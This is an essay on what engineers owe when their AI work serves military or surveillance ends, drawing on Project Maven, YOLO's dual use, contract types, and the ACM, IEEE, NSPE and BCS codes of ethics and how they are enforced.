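# Engineers' ethical obligations in military and surveillance AI work: professional codes, technical culture and employee protest

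## Dual-use AI work and the engineers who do it

Armies, police forces and intelligence agencies now rely on artificial intelligence that civilian companies and university laboratories developed, often for other purposes. This raises the question of what the engineers who build such systems owe to the people the systems may harm or protect, to their employers and to the countries they live in. Some engineers refuse the work, while others regard it as a duty because they believe that a democratic country needs capable armed forces and that few people have the skills to equip them. The dispute reached the general public in 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. It intensified again in 2026 over agreements that let the Pentagon use commercial AI models.

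The dispute raises three questions: what engineers owe, what influences whether they act on those obligations, and what happens when they act together by letter, walkout or resignation. These questions are harder to answer because military software, unlike a howitzer, is mostly not distinct from its civilian counterparts.

### From a research paper to a drone analyst's screen

Dual-use technology can serve both civilian and military or surveillance purposes. The term comes from export control. EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal portal, defines dual-use items as those, including software, that have both civil and military uses. The regulation it summarises also controls exports of cyber-surveillance technology that could help violate human rights. The definition depends on what an item can do, whatever its maker intended, so it covers most AI software. Because the label is so broad, it explains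 little without a look at how a particular technique moves between civilian and military uses. Object detection, the task of locating each object in an image with a box and naming it, is a good example.

One of the best-known object detectors is YOLO, short for "you only look once". Redmon and Farhadi (2018) described its third version in *YOLOv3*, a jokey technical report. The network divides the picture into a grid and outputs three candidate boxes for each cell. Each box comes with 85 numbers. Four give its position and size, one gives the network's confidence that the box holds any object, and eighty are scores for the kinds of object in the training set, such as people, trucks and zebras. The box's horizontal centre is x = c + σ(t), where c is the left edge of the cell, t is an output of the network, and σ squeezes t into the range from 0 to 1 so that the centre cannot leave the cell.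 Its width is w = p × exp(s), where p is a template width and s is another output that stretches or shrinks it. Neither formula depends on what the box encloses. To detect tanks instead of zebras, a user changes the labelled pictures and retrains the network. On small images the detector needed 22 milliseconds per picture, fast enough for live video.

Biologists also use YOLO to find animals in photographs. *Large-Scale Coastal Marine Wildlife Monitoring with Aerial Imagery* describes a survey of Argentina's Valdés Peninsula in which a later version, YOLOv10x, detected southern elephant seals and South American sea lions in photographs of the coast taken from a crewed aircraft. Its F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are right with the share of animals found, were between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 is perfect. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab has its own detector for aerial wildlife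 images. *Overhead Wildlife Locator (OWL)* (Chacón, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that this detector, trained on pictures of a different herd, came within 3.1% of the true number of caribou in test images from an Alaskan census. Ecologists also use MegaDetector on images from automatic cameras strapped to trees. According to *ShadowWolf* (2025), it detects animals, people and vehicles and now runs on YOLO; earlier versions used TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

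Drone analysts also count people and vehicles. Allen (2017) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that before Maven, the Pentagon's analysts did this by watching screens and typing the totals into a spreadsheet or a PowerPoint slide. A team working round the clock got through only a fraction of what a single drone recorded. Maven's first task was to automate this work. The US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End* quotes Maven's leader, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, as saying that the software would begin with 38 classes of object and that he hoped one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. According to the company statement that Defense News (2018) carried, Google contributed open-source tools for recognising objects in unclassified data. The tools came from TensorFlow, the library that MegaDetector used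 to run on.

Cukor also said that AI would not select targets any time soon. Allen admired the project and thought the United States was right to pursue more like it while Russia and China did the same, but he saw how little separated it from selecting targets. Counting cars in footage matters little, but the same footage can help establish whether a particular person is taking part in hostilities and has therefore become a lawful target. Maven later grew into a targeting system.

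*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens et al., 2026), a study from European arms manufacturers, including Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, and research institutes, tested how well civilian detectors work on military targets. The team took YOLO and rival detectors as published, merged their labels into "person" and "vehicle", and ran them on 3,316 video frames from sites in France and Norway, with T-72 tanks among the vehicles and trees or rain in the way. The best model approached an average precision of 30%, on a scale where a perfect detector scores 100%. Further training on a public set of drone pictures of Chinese towns improved the results on aerial images, but not enough, and the team concluded that training on military images is still crucial. Maven also required extensive preparation of data. According to Allen,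 people had to label more than 150,000 images one by one to make its first training sets. Engineers can thus reuse the design and code of a civilian detector freely, but somebody still has to deliberately label images and train the detector for military use. I think people too easily forget this when they call a technique dual-use and say no more.

Much research nonetheless feeds into surveillance. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) linked papers from the leading computer vision conference to the patents that cite them. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50% in the 1990s to 79% in the 2010s. These figures exclude papers that no patent cites. The researchers classed a patent as surveillance if it contained certain indicator words, so they may have counted documents that mention security cameras among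 a dozen other uses. A citation is also weaker evidence of surveillance use than a product. Still, the classification relied on the patent holders' own words, which makes it hard to attribute the whole pattern to unforeseen misuse.

Redmon foresaw this dual use. He and Farhadi ended the YOLOv3 report by hoping that most people would use computer vision for things like counting zebras. They also remarked sourly on the military's role in funding the field, and a footnote acknowledged funding from the Office of Naval Research and Google. In February 2020, Redmon announced that he had stopped doing vision research because the military applications and privacy concerns had become "impossible to ignore", as The Decoder reported in *Well-known AI researcher quits*. Some colleagues sympathised, while others thought he was just the sort of person who should have stayed. Other people built the later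 versions of YOLO that counted Argentine seals and looked for tanks in the snow.

### Three kinds of contract

Redmon could at least read the papers that cited his. An engineer inside a large company works on a product that other people sell. What the engineer can find out about its use, and how much power the company has over that use, depend a good deal on the kind of contract the company has signed.

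Engineers know most about how their work will be used when a project is built for one military customer, because they know who the customer is and roughly what the system is for. Maven is the standard example. González, in *Militarising Big Tech*, writes that more than ten Google employees worked on it. Workers a step or two down the supply chain can lack this knowledge. Google's partner CrowdFlower paid online pieceworkers to label images for the project, and González writes that they apparently did not know what they were helping to build. The supplier decides what to make, can negotiate conditions, and can decline to renew the contract, but it has less control once it has handed the software over. If the software is open source, as TensorFlow is, the supplier cannot keep it from the customer at all, though Google could still withhold its engineers' time from Maven.

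Governments also rent storage, computing power and ready-made software from cloud companies, as Israel does from Amazon and Google under Project Nimbus, a 2021 contract worth $1.2 billion. An engineer who maintains a storage service writes the same code whether the files belong to a hospital or an intelligence unit, and ordinarily has no reason to learn which. For *AI’s Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State*, Lazare interviewed people who had been in this position. Hossam Nasr worked on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and says he did not know that the Israeli military was using it. Shaad Hussain wanted to avoid the weapons industry and was glad to join Cisco, the networking company, to work on a product for hospitals and universities. He later became certain that Cisco supplied the Israeli military, but he still cannot tell whether his own product was included. Lazare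 writes from the protesters' side, and some of the workers she interviewed suspect their employers of hiding military business, which is hard to check. But even without concealment, engineers would face this uncertainty because the companies sell the same product to all their customers.

A cloud supplier can set terms of use and switch off a service, but it may learn of a breach late or from someone else. In September 2025, Microsoft ended some of its services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, after journalists revealed that Azure was storing millions of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

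Engineers know least about how their work will be used when the company sells access to a general-purpose model, an AI model such as Gemini or Claude that is built for many tasks rather than for one customer's purpose. Someone who improves the model's ability to summarise long documents improves it for both law students and intelligence officers, and cannot point to a component that serves only the latter. The engineer may know that the company has a military agreement, but not what soldiers will type into the model next year. The supplier has some means of control that a cloud provider lacks, since it can train the model to decline certain requests and can watch for misuse as long as the model runs on machines whose traffic it can see. On a classified network it may see very little, so much depends on the wording of the contract.

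That is why the wording is now openly disputed. Under an "any lawful use" term, a government may use the model for any lawful purpose, and the supplier gives up the right to set stricter limits. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected to the use of its models for autonomous weapons targeting and domestic surveillance, though it did not object to military customers as such. According to Lazare, the Pentagon responded by dropping a $200 million contract and trying to stop its other contractors from doing business with the company.

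These kinds of contract can overlap. A ministry may get a general-purpose model through a cloud contract, and the supplier's own engineers may then adapt it for one military unit. Those engineers will know much more about how it is used than the colleagues who trained it.

### Professional codes and unlicensed engineers

Engineers seeking guidance on such work can turn to a professional code, a statement of duties that a professional society issues to its members. These codes usually combine broad principles, such as honesty and concern for the public, with specific rules on competence, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The codes of four societies are most relevant here. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, is an international society of computing researchers and practitioners. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has a wider membership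 across electrical engineering, electronics and computing, and also publishes technical standards, including the one for Wi-Fi. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) represents licensed engineers of every branch in the United States. The British Computer Society (BCS), which now calls itself the Chartered Institute for IT, holds a royal charter and can award its members chartered status, a formal mark of professional standing.

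A person can build AI systems for a whole career without joining a professional society or holding a licence. Doctors need a licence to practise, and in the United States so do civil engineers who take charge of designing a public bridge. A public authority grants the licence and can revoke it, so the employer is not the only one with a say in how the holder behaves. The licence also gives the holder some leverage, because a firm whose engineer refuses to seal a drawing must find another licensed engineer who will. When a software engineer refuses a task, the manager can give it to anyone else who can write the code.

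American engineering bodies tried to bring software into the licensing system. NSPE members argued for a licence for software engineers whose work affects public health, safety and welfare, such as work on emergency dispatch, information security and power grids. According to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018), the society developed a professional examination with two branches of the IEEE and the Texas licensing board, and candidates could first take it in 2013. Only 81 candidates took it in five sittings, and NCEES, the national council that runs such examinations, decided to discontinue it after April 2019. IEEE-USA InSight attributed part of the failure to the requirement that candidates first pass a test of engineering fundamentals, for which many competent software engineers had the wrong background. The licence probably also attracted few people because the law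 did not require it for most software engineering jobs. Software engineers who want a licence can still take the examination in computer engineering.

Most software engineers, then, face questions about military work simply as employees. Many doctors are employees too, but a doctor who obeys a hospital's order to break the rules of medicine could lose the right to practise, and both sides know it. A software company's staff have no such rule to point to. They don't choose the customers, they may learn of a contract from the newspapers, and in most of the United States an employer can dismiss them for almost any reason the law does not specifically forbid. In October 2024 Nasr organised a vigil on Microsoft's campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and the company dismissed him by telephone the next day.

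## What the professional codes say about weapons and surveillance

None of the main computing and engineering codes mentions weapons. Their general rules on harm, privacy, confidentiality and the public good cover military and surveillance work, but engineers have to decide themselves how to apply them to a targeting system or a database of faces. The ACM code has the most detailed rules, and its drafters rewrote one of them with the defence industry in mind.

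### The ACM code

ACM (2018) published the current code in a booklet with case studies and classroom exercises. Each principle is a single sentence followed by at least a paragraph of guidance, and most of the guidance uses the word "should". *ACM Code of Ethics*, the drafters' Communications of the ACM article about their third draft, reports that the draft used "should" 76 times and "must" three times. The drafters preferred "should" because two principles can conflict, and a member who "must" follow both would then break the code whatever they did.

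When principles conflict, the public good matters most. Under Principle 1.1, computing professionals should contribute to human well-being, promote human rights and give priority to the needs of less advantaged people. The principle describes "all people" as stakeholders, and the drafters explained that "the public" means everyone affected. It therefore includes the people a drone films, whatever their nationality. Principle 3.1 makes the public good the central concern at every stage of a project, from research to disposal. It applies especially to leaders, but the code treats anyone with influence over a group as a leader, so a senior developer with no managerial title has this duty too.

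Two principles bear on whether to do a piece of work. Principle 2.5 requires a thorough evaluation of risks, with "extraordinary care" over machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them often or not deploy it. Principle 2.6 is mainly about competence, but it ends by making the professional's own ethical judgement the final guide in deciding whether to work on an assignment. Engineers can cite that sentence whether they refuse military work or accept it. The previous code, ACM (1992), had much the same sentence, followed by a warning, missing from the 2018 text, that people who carry out an assignment "against one's own judgment" are still responsible for the consequences.

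Principle 1.6, on privacy, limits the use of personal information to legitimate ends that do not violate anyone's rights. Professionals should collect only the minimum necessary, let people give informed consent to automatic collection, and not reuse the information for another purpose without consent. Much police and intelligence surveillance cannot meet the consent requirement because it works only if its subjects do not know about it. The principle has no exception for such work, although the drafters took care to allow for military work in the harm clause. Read literally, the code is therefore stricter about surveillance than about injury. An engineer who thinks a covert programme is justified has to argue that the word "should" leaves room for exceptions.

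Three more principles can conflict on secret projects. Under Principle 1.7, professionals should keep confidences unless the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, and even then they should disclose it only to "appropriate authorities". Principle 2.7 encourages them to tell the public about the limitations and vulnerabilities of computer systems. Principle 2.3 requires them to obey laws and their employer's policies unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. They should consider challenging a bad rule through existing channels before breaking it, and must accept responsibility if they do break it.

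### How the harm clause changed

The harm clause, Principle 1.2, is the part of the code most relevant to weapons. The 1992 version prohibited the use of computing "in ways that result in harm" to users, the general public, employees or employers. It defined harm as injury or negative consequences, gave lost information and damaged property as examples, and made no exception for harm in a good cause. Weapons hit people who plainly belong to the general public, even if one could argue that enemy soldiers do not. Some members read the clause literally. After the society's magazine ran a debate on autonomous weapons in December 2015, Østvold, a reader in Oslo, wrote in to urge members to reread the code's first two imperatives and consider whether they should be working on any kind of weapon.

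When the society revised the code, its drafters moved away from the prohibition in steps. They wrote in Communications of the ACM, in an article about their second draft, that causing harm is sometimes not unethical, and that people often cite self-defence and a just war as examples. They put this exception into the definition of harm, which now meant negative consequences, "especially when those consequences are significant and unjust". The first example was "unjustified death".

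According to the drafters, some commenters still found the principle inconsistent with work for the military or the police, because some of their systems are partly meant to cause harm. Others pointed out that almost every system does some harm. The drafters responded by adding a sentence to the third draft. When harm is an intentional part of a system, it requires those responsible to ensure that the harm is "ethically justified" and to minimise unintended harm. According to a footnote in ACM (2017), an annotated comparison of the two drafts, the drafters did not want anyone to read the code as a ban on defence industry jobs.

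The same draft replaced "unjustified death" with "unjustified physical or mental injury" in its examples of harm. No footnote explains the change. Death is an injury, so the meaning may be unchanged, but the clause that governs weapons no longer mentions death. The final version, which the ACM Council adopted on 22 June 2018, changed the wording again in several places. Most importantly for weapons, it requires members to minimise all harm, intended or not.

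The clause does not define "ethically justified". The drafters declined requests to define "harm" and "public good", partly because social values change and partly because they expected professionals to maintain their own skill in ethical reflection. They also decided against separate principles for artificial intelligence, because they thought that the specific duties follow from the general ones and that the society can update supporting material more easily than the code.

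### Becker's objection and the case for the clause

Four months after the code's adoption, Christoph Becker of the University of Toronto argued in *An analysis of Principle 1.2 in the new ACM Code Of Ethics* (2018) that the new clause condones intentional harm far too broadly. He praised most of the revision but thought this one change negated it.

One of Becker's complaints is that the clause does not require the good an act does to outweigh its harm. Its distinction between intended and unintended harm resembles the doctrine of double effect, a principle in moral philosophy about acts with both good and bad results, but that doctrine does include this requirement. Becker gave the example of a team that wants to end a war and can build either a bomb that disables electronics or a hydrogen bomb. The third draft required the team to minimise only the harm it did not intend, which made the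 hydrogen bomb the more attractive choice. The final wording fixes this problem. Becker had criticised the draft on Twitter, but he writes that he does not know what prompted the change.

But minimising harm does not ensure that it is proportionate. A police force could use the least tear gas that will clear a square of peaceful demonstrators and still do more harm than clearing the square is worth. A defender of the clause would answer that nobody can justify harm ethically without weighing it against the good it does, so the clause already requires proportionality. That is a fair reply, but engineers need to know some moral philosophy to infer this requirement, which the drafters could have stated explicitly.

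Becker also objected that the clause lets the people who cause the harm approve it themselves. A university researcher who wants to run a risky study on human subjects needs permission from an ethics board. Under the harm clause, engineers building a weapon must "ensure" that the harm is justified, but they need not persuade anyone outside the project. This seems to be his best point, because even people who accept that some weapons are justified have reason to doubt a manufacturer's verdict on its own product.

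He also noticed that every example of harm in the clause's definition includes the word "unjustified". Someone convinced that an injury is justified could therefore argue that it is not harm, in which case there would be no duty to minimise it.

Becker's use of the code to argue against its own harm clause is less convincing. Under Principle 2.3, a rule may be unethical if it has an inadequate moral basis or causes recognisable harm, and Becker concludes that the harm clause is such a rule. To show that its moral basis is inadequate, however, he would first have to show that the clause permits something wrong, which is the question in dispute.

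Becker wanted the ACM to state openly where it stands on the weapons industry. He did not claim that the code must exclude the military, and he called his own view on that unimportant. He asked whether the ACM meant to fall behind the standards of the Google and Microsoft employees who were protesting their companies' government work that year.

Much of the case for the clause is that the rule it replaced was flawed. Anyone who believes that a country may defend itself by force, a belief that just-war theory develops in detail, must reject a rule against all computing that results in harm. Such a rule also gives little help to people who do military work, since an air force programmer would learn from it only that the job is a breach, not how to do it less harmfully. Becker reports that some of the drafters defended the change by arguing that the code had to cover military personnel.

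The clause also applies beyond weapons. The ACM's booklet includes a fictional case in which a hosting company, Rogue Services, shelters criminals who spread malicious software and refuses every request to stop. Security firms and government bodies write a worm, a program that spreads by itself, to destroy the criminals' services. The 1992 wording would appear to forbid the worm because it is meant to do damage. The ACM considers it acceptable if its developers tried other approaches first and confined its effects to Rogue's systems. The ACM adds that they should take precautions to protect the data of Rogue's honest customers.

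The booklet also has a classroom exercise about a bomb for destroying missile sites in caves. A programmer called Pat sees no need for accurate guidance, because the explosion will destroy everything within an area 1,000 metres across, and reasons that Principle 1.2 allows intentional harm anyway. The ACM calls this a "narrow interpretation" and has students search the rest of the code for the people and duties that Pat has overlooked. The ACM assumes here that a member may work on a bomb, but it questions whether the member may do so carelessly.

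These examples show that the drafters did not regard the clause as general permission. The examples do not answer Becker's point about outside approval, because the ACM puts the missing conditions in teaching material that an employer has no reason to read. The ACM could have required independent review of systems meant to cause harm without prohibiting any of them.

### Q Industries

The ACM has applied the clause to automated weapons once, in a fictional *Case Study*. In it, a defence contractor, Q Industries, makes bomb-disposal robots and crowd-monitoring drones and sells them to armies and police forces. Protesters damage the vehicles with rocks and guns. Q responds by adding facial recognition, to record who is present and identify possible threats, and then automatic tear gas, pepper spray and acoustic weapons. Several governments secretly ask for lethal versions, with capabilities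 ranging from shooting known individuals to using small explosives. When Q's leaders agree, several of the original engineers resign. Some had already warned that someone could tamper with the machines and replace the tear gas with poison. Q learns that the engineers plan to speak publicly and sues them for breaking their confidentiality agreements.

The ACM first faults Q for using facial recognition at protests, which could suppress free speech and so conflicts with Principle 1.1. Q failed to take extraordinary care over this risk, and the system also invaded bystanders' privacy. The lethal weapons would then subject innocent people to "pain or death without due process", an unjustified harm that violates Principle 1.2. The harm clause therefore rules out some defence industry products.

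The ACM's reasoning suits policing better than war. Soldiers fire on enemy soldiers without due process, so its absence cannot by itself rule out a battlefield weapon. If Q had sold its armed vehicles only to an army resisting an invasion, most of the ACM's reasons would be weaker or no longer apply, and the analysis gives little indication of how the ACM would judge that sale.

The ACM firmly concludes that the engineers were right to warn the public and would be justified in breaking their agreements. It cites Principle 1.7 in support, which is odd because that principle permits disclosure only to appropriate authorities. Principle 2.7, on public awareness, and the harm clause's passage on whistle-blowing support this conclusion better.

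Although the ACM approves of the engineers' conduct, it also concludes that "Q's lawsuit is justified" and that they must accept the consequences. This reflects a respectable idea from civil disobedience, that a person may be right to break a rule and still have to accept the penalty. But Principle 2.3, which the ACM cites, concerns only the responsibility of the person who breaks the rule. It does not establish that a company acts rightly when it sues people for exposing what the ACM itself calls a violation of its code.

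### Other codes

Q's managers would fare worse under the *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, which the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society jointly approved in the 1990s. Clause 5.12 forbids managers to punish anyone for expressing ethical concerns about a project, and clause 5.11 forbids them to ask for anything inconsistent with the code. Q could reply that it was suing over a broken contract, but the engineers broke the contract, or were about to, by expressing their concerns.

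This older code is also stricter about products. Under clause 1.03, engineers may approve software only if they have good reason to believe that it is safe, has passed suitable tests and will not make people's lives worse, reduce their privacy or damage the environment. Clause 6.10 requires them to avoid associations with organisations in conflict with the code. The code makes no exception for justified harm, so an engineer who read it literally would have to turn down most weapons work and nearly all surveillance work. But the code discourages literal reading. The words "as appropriate" introduce the clauses under seven of the eight principles, and the preamble warns against using the clauses to separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct in all situations.

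The IEEE code is much shorter. It begins with the public welfare clause, under which members hold paramount the safety, health and welfare of the public, and it requires them to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public. Members also agree to improve society's understanding of new technologies, including "intelligent systems". The current text dates from June 2020 (IEEE, 2020). Its recent additions include a duty "to protect the privacy of others". The Institute (2021), the society's own publication, attributed this addition to a review of policies that nobody had re-examined in many years. The privacy duty has no conditions, not even the ACM's reference to legitimate ends. The code also does not resolve the main difficulty that weapons pose for the public welfare clause, which is that a weapon may protect one public by killing members of another.

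NSPE's code has the same clause and adds another rule. According to NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, engineers whose superiors overrule them in circumstances that endanger life or property must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The rule fits defects, such as a fuse that may go off in storage. It cannot sensibly cover a weapon that works as intended, because every weapon endangers life.

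NSPE also issued the most recent interpretation of an engineering society's code for weapons work, *Design of Safe and Lethal Munitions Handling Equipment* (Case 25-1), an opinion in its Board of Ethical Review's 2025 series. Engineer Z works on equipment for loading live shells, bombs and missiles. The equipment protects the crews from accidents and also lets them fire more quickly and reliably. The second purpose troubles Z, who offers to finish the project but asks to transfer to a team that does no munitions work. The board found it ethical to work on protecting military personnel, and equally ethical to decline, as a matter of conscience, to make weapons more lethal. It noted that some engineers choose to build weapons and others do not, and that Z might save more lives by staying. If the firm cannot arrange a transfer, Z will probably have to resign. In a footnote, the board says it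 "is not deciding on the ethics of war".

The opinion relies on Case 06-8, in which NSPE's board considered an engineer whom the Army Reserve had called up to do design work. The board called the right to follow one's conscience a fundamental human right that no civil or military authority can take away. But it acknowledged that an engineer in uniform generally cannot resign or report to an outside body, so military law governs in practice. The board also cited Case 82-5, about an engineer who objected to a defence subcontractor's costs and delays. In that case it held that he had a right, but not a duty, to keep protesting, because the code requires engineers to withdraw and report only when public health, safety or welfare is in danger.

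The BCS code is the least demanding. Its introduction limits it to individual conduct, "not the nature of the business or ethics" of the employer or client (BCS, 2022). Members must have "due regard" for other people's privacy, security and wellbeing and for the legitimate rights of third parties. Third parties include anyone the members' work might affect, including people unaware of it. A British engineer can therefore use the code to object to a careless design, but hardly to object to the employer making missiles.

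The society's specialist group for defence has its own additional code, which BCS says is in line with the values of both the society and the UK's Ministry of Defence. Members must avoid public statements that could "undermine public confidence in Defence". An accurate warning that a military detector often fails could easily do that, yet the ACM's Principle 2.7 encourages professionals to discuss a system's limitations in public. The restriction applies only to people who join the group, but the ministry is an important customer of the society. *SC1B/DDSFTW114* (Ministry of Defence, 2025) records the ministry's purchase of BCS memberships to help make its digital workforce more professional.

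None of these codes appears to have gained a clause on military AI in 2025 or 2026. Case 25-1 is about loading equipment and does not extend to software that identifies targets. Britain's Institution of Civil Engineers revised its code in April 2026, partly because of AI (ICE 2026), but its members work on infrastructure such as bridges and railways. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose code is most obviously meant for AI engineers, adapted it from the ACM's and kept the harm clause. On privacy, however, AAAI replaced the requirement of legitimate ends and respect for rights with compliance with "applicable laws and regulations". This change weakens the code as a check on state surveillance, which is often lawful because states write the laws that govern it.

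Some research conferences have explicit rules on weapons or surveillance. NeurIPS, one of the largest in machine learning, does not accept research "whose primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems". Its code also rules out surveillance that predicts protected categories, such as race, or endangers anyone's well-being. ICML, another large conference, lists the real-time collection of biometric information in public for law enforcement among its ethical concerns for 2026. These rules govern what researchers may present, so an engineer whose paper NeurIPS rejects can still build the same weapon at work. The NeurIPS rule on weapons also allows a general object-detection method that could be used in weapons, because increasing lethality is not its primary goal.

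### A detector for drone footage

Suppose that a software company asks an engineer to retrain a civilian object detector to find people and vehicles in military drone video, which was Project Maven's first task. The customer says analysts will use the detector for counting. Suppose also that the engineer belongs to all four societies, so all their codes apply.

An engineer must first decide whether to take the job, and the codes leave that choice open. The ACM's Principle 2.6 leaves it to the engineer's ethical judgement, NSPE's board would respect either decision, and the BCS code does not cover the employer's line of business. Engineers who refuse can cite a code to their manager, but it does not oblige the manager to find them other work.

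If the engineer accepts, the harm clause applies differently depending on what the detector is for. When analysts use it only to count lorries, any harm is unintended, and the engineer's duty is to foresee and reduce accidents. When its detections help to select targets, harm is intentional, and "those responsible" must ensure that it is justified. It is unclear from the clause whether this means everyone who worked on the software or only the officers and executives who chose its use. But a person can hardly ensure that harm is justified without knowing what the harm will be, so an engineer who takes the clause seriously has to ask the customer about targeting and has good grounds for stopping if the customer does not answer.

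The duty to minimise harm also depends on the use, because the detector setting that minimises harm in one use may not do so in another. Someone has to set the threshold, which is the confidence score above which the detector reports an object. Suppose footage shows 100 people. With a high threshold, the detector reports 70 of them and 5 things that are not people. With a low threshold, it reports 95 of them and 60 false alarms. An analyst checking that a street is empty before a strike needs the low threshold, because the high one misses 30 people, any of whom could die. The low threshold may be more dangerous when an analyst is looking for fighters to attack, since every false alarm is a possible target.

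The codes leave engineers little discretion about testing and honesty. Civilian detectors do poorly on military scenes, as the European arms makers' tests showed. An engineer who approved such a model based on its civilian scores would breach the ACM's Principle 2.5 and clause 1.03 of the software engineering code, and anyone who described it to the customer as reliable would breach the IEEE's requirement of honest and realistic claims. If a manager overruled the engineer and shipped the model anyway, the NSPE code would require the engineer to notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority, because lives are at stake. On a classified project, that authority is probably inside the government. These duties all concern how well the detector works, so they don't prevent an engineer from building an accurate weapon.

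The people in the footage have not agreed to appear in it. If the detector only counts figures a few pixels high, it may collect no personal information. It does collect personal information once analysts use it to follow one man from his house to his workplace, and the ACM's rules on consent, minimum collection and reuse then count against it, as do the IEEE's privacy duty and clause 3.12 of the software engineering code. Training pictures from earlier surveillance flights would raise the same problem, because retraining puts that footage to a new use. Few military programmes could satisfy these rules as written. The engineer has to judge whether the purpose is important enough to override them, and the codes' only guidance on that is the general priority of the public good.

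The codes differ most over what the engineer may disclose after discovering that the customer is using the detector to choose targets and that the company has hidden this from its staff. Clause 2.05 of the software engineering code protects confidential information only where secrecy is consistent with the public interest and the law. The ACM's Principle 1.7 would allow a report to the appropriate authorities if the secret is evidence of a breach of the law or the code, and the Q Industries verdict also accepts a warning to the public. Under the BCS code, members may disclose confidential information only with their employer's or client's permission or when legislation requires it, although the guidance tells them to support colleagues who blow the whistle in good faith. The BCS also provides that no other society's code can "diminish or negate" its own. An engineer who took the story to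 a newspaper could therefore have the ACM's approval but face disciplinary proceedings at the BCS.

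## What force the codes have

Engineers who get into a dispute over military work usually have more to fear from their employer than from a professional society, which can take away only membership and its privileges. The society's code might still help an engineer contest a dismissal, or lead someone to decide differently before any dispute begins. The law and the research give limited support for both possibilities.

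### Expulsion and loss of a licence

ACM can admonish members, suspend them, bar them from its conferences, refuse to publish their papers or expel them. Under a 2022 policy, the chair of its ethics committee screens each complaint, which should normally arrive within 180 days of the alleged violation. A member who rejects the chair's finding can have a hearing before the ACM Council, the society's governing body. A penalty then requires the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. ACM now also has a committee that hears appeals from members if they file within 30 days.

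This procedure is poorly suited to complaints about military work. Outsiders may learn of a secret project years after the deadline, and the chair then decides whether to accept a late complaint. The chair and the chief executive can also decline any complaint, for example because another organisation has "a more substantial interest" in the dispute. A defence ministry could claim such an interest in almost any complaint about its weapons.

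Communications of the ACM reported in 2023 that the society, which has roughly 100,000 members, received only five to ten complaints a year under its code. Two to five of those fell within the code's scope and came with enough evidence to investigate. By comparison, it received about 100 complaints a year about plagiarism and other publishing offences. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society*, Don Gotterbarn, who helped lead the code's 2018 revision, said that ACM had disciplined or expelled some members under the 1992 code, but "It didn't happen a lot". ACM keeps most outcomes confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of these cases involved weapons or surveillance.

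The cases that societies have made public concern behaviour among researchers. In June 2021 the ACM Council voted unanimously to expel a professor who had corrupted peer review at at least three conferences, according to *Upholding ACM's Principles* in Communications of the ACM. It also banned him from publishing with ACM until 2036. IEEE's bylaws provide for expulsion, suspension, loss of membership grade and censure (IEEE, 2022). In its *Notice to Membership* (2023), IEEE's board announced a five-year suspension under the code's prohibition on harassment.

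A long publishing ban can ruin an academic's career, but a developer who writes no papers would lose little by being expelled. In 2023 ACM consulted its members on a draft policy that would have allowed it to tell an employer when it had found an employee guilty of a serious violation. Such a report would do little harm to someone who had built a weapon at the employer's request, though it could hurt someone who had cheated the employer.

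NSPE's code has more force because many NSPE members hold licences. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review only publishes opinions, and complaints about a licensed engineer go to the state licensing board. In NSPE's *Duty To Report Violation*, the reviewers preferred engineers to complain under their own names but declined to call an anonymous complaint unethical. The licensing boards have legal powers and apply state rules, which overlap with NSPE's code. Raybon's *Disciplinary Actions* explains that Florida's legislature authorised its board's staff to investigate and prosecute complaints against licensed engineers. According to PDH-Pro's *Professional Engineer Disciplinary Actions*, a guide for engineers, boards can impose fines, supervised probation and suspension, and can revoke a licence, which effectively ends a person's practice in that jurisdiction. A civil engineer who designs public bridges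 would then have to find other work, whereas a programmer expelled from ACM could keep the same job.

Licensing also doesn't cover most of the people who make weapons, including those who work on hardware. Most American states exempt engineers who design products for a manufacturer, on the theory that the company is responsible for the product. A missile designer, like the programmer who writes the missile's software, may therefore not be subject to a licensing board.

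Anderson, Johnson and colleagues, writing about ACM's 1992 code, described the older idea that a code and a review board would deter misconduct and so convince the public that a profession could regulate itself. Computing never gained the legal control over practice that medicine did, so its professional societies have little to withhold from anyone who violates a code.

### Dismissal for refusing the work

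Under the American rule of at-will employment, an employer can dismiss an engineer for refusing a military project, but the rule has exceptions. Courts in many states let employees sue if their dismissal violated public policy, typically because they were fired for refusing to break the law. Engineers might hope that a professional code also counts as public policy.

In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted that a professional code may sometimes express public policy. Grace Pierce, a doctor, had objected on grounds of medical ethics to developing a drug that contained a large amount of saccharin, which some researchers then suspected of causing cancer. The court still ruled against her because the drug's safety was debatable and the company could not test it on people without the government's permission. It added that employees who refuse to do research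 solely because of their personal morals have no right to keep their jobs.

An engineer who relied on the ACM code in court would have a harder case than Pierce. Courts look for a clear rule that the employer's order would break, and the code leaves decisions about military work to the engineer's judgement. This flexibility makes the code acceptable to both pacifists and weapons designers, but it also makes it weak evidence in court. An engineer who refused an order to hide a detector's test failures from the customer would have a stronger case, especially if hiding them amounted to fraud.

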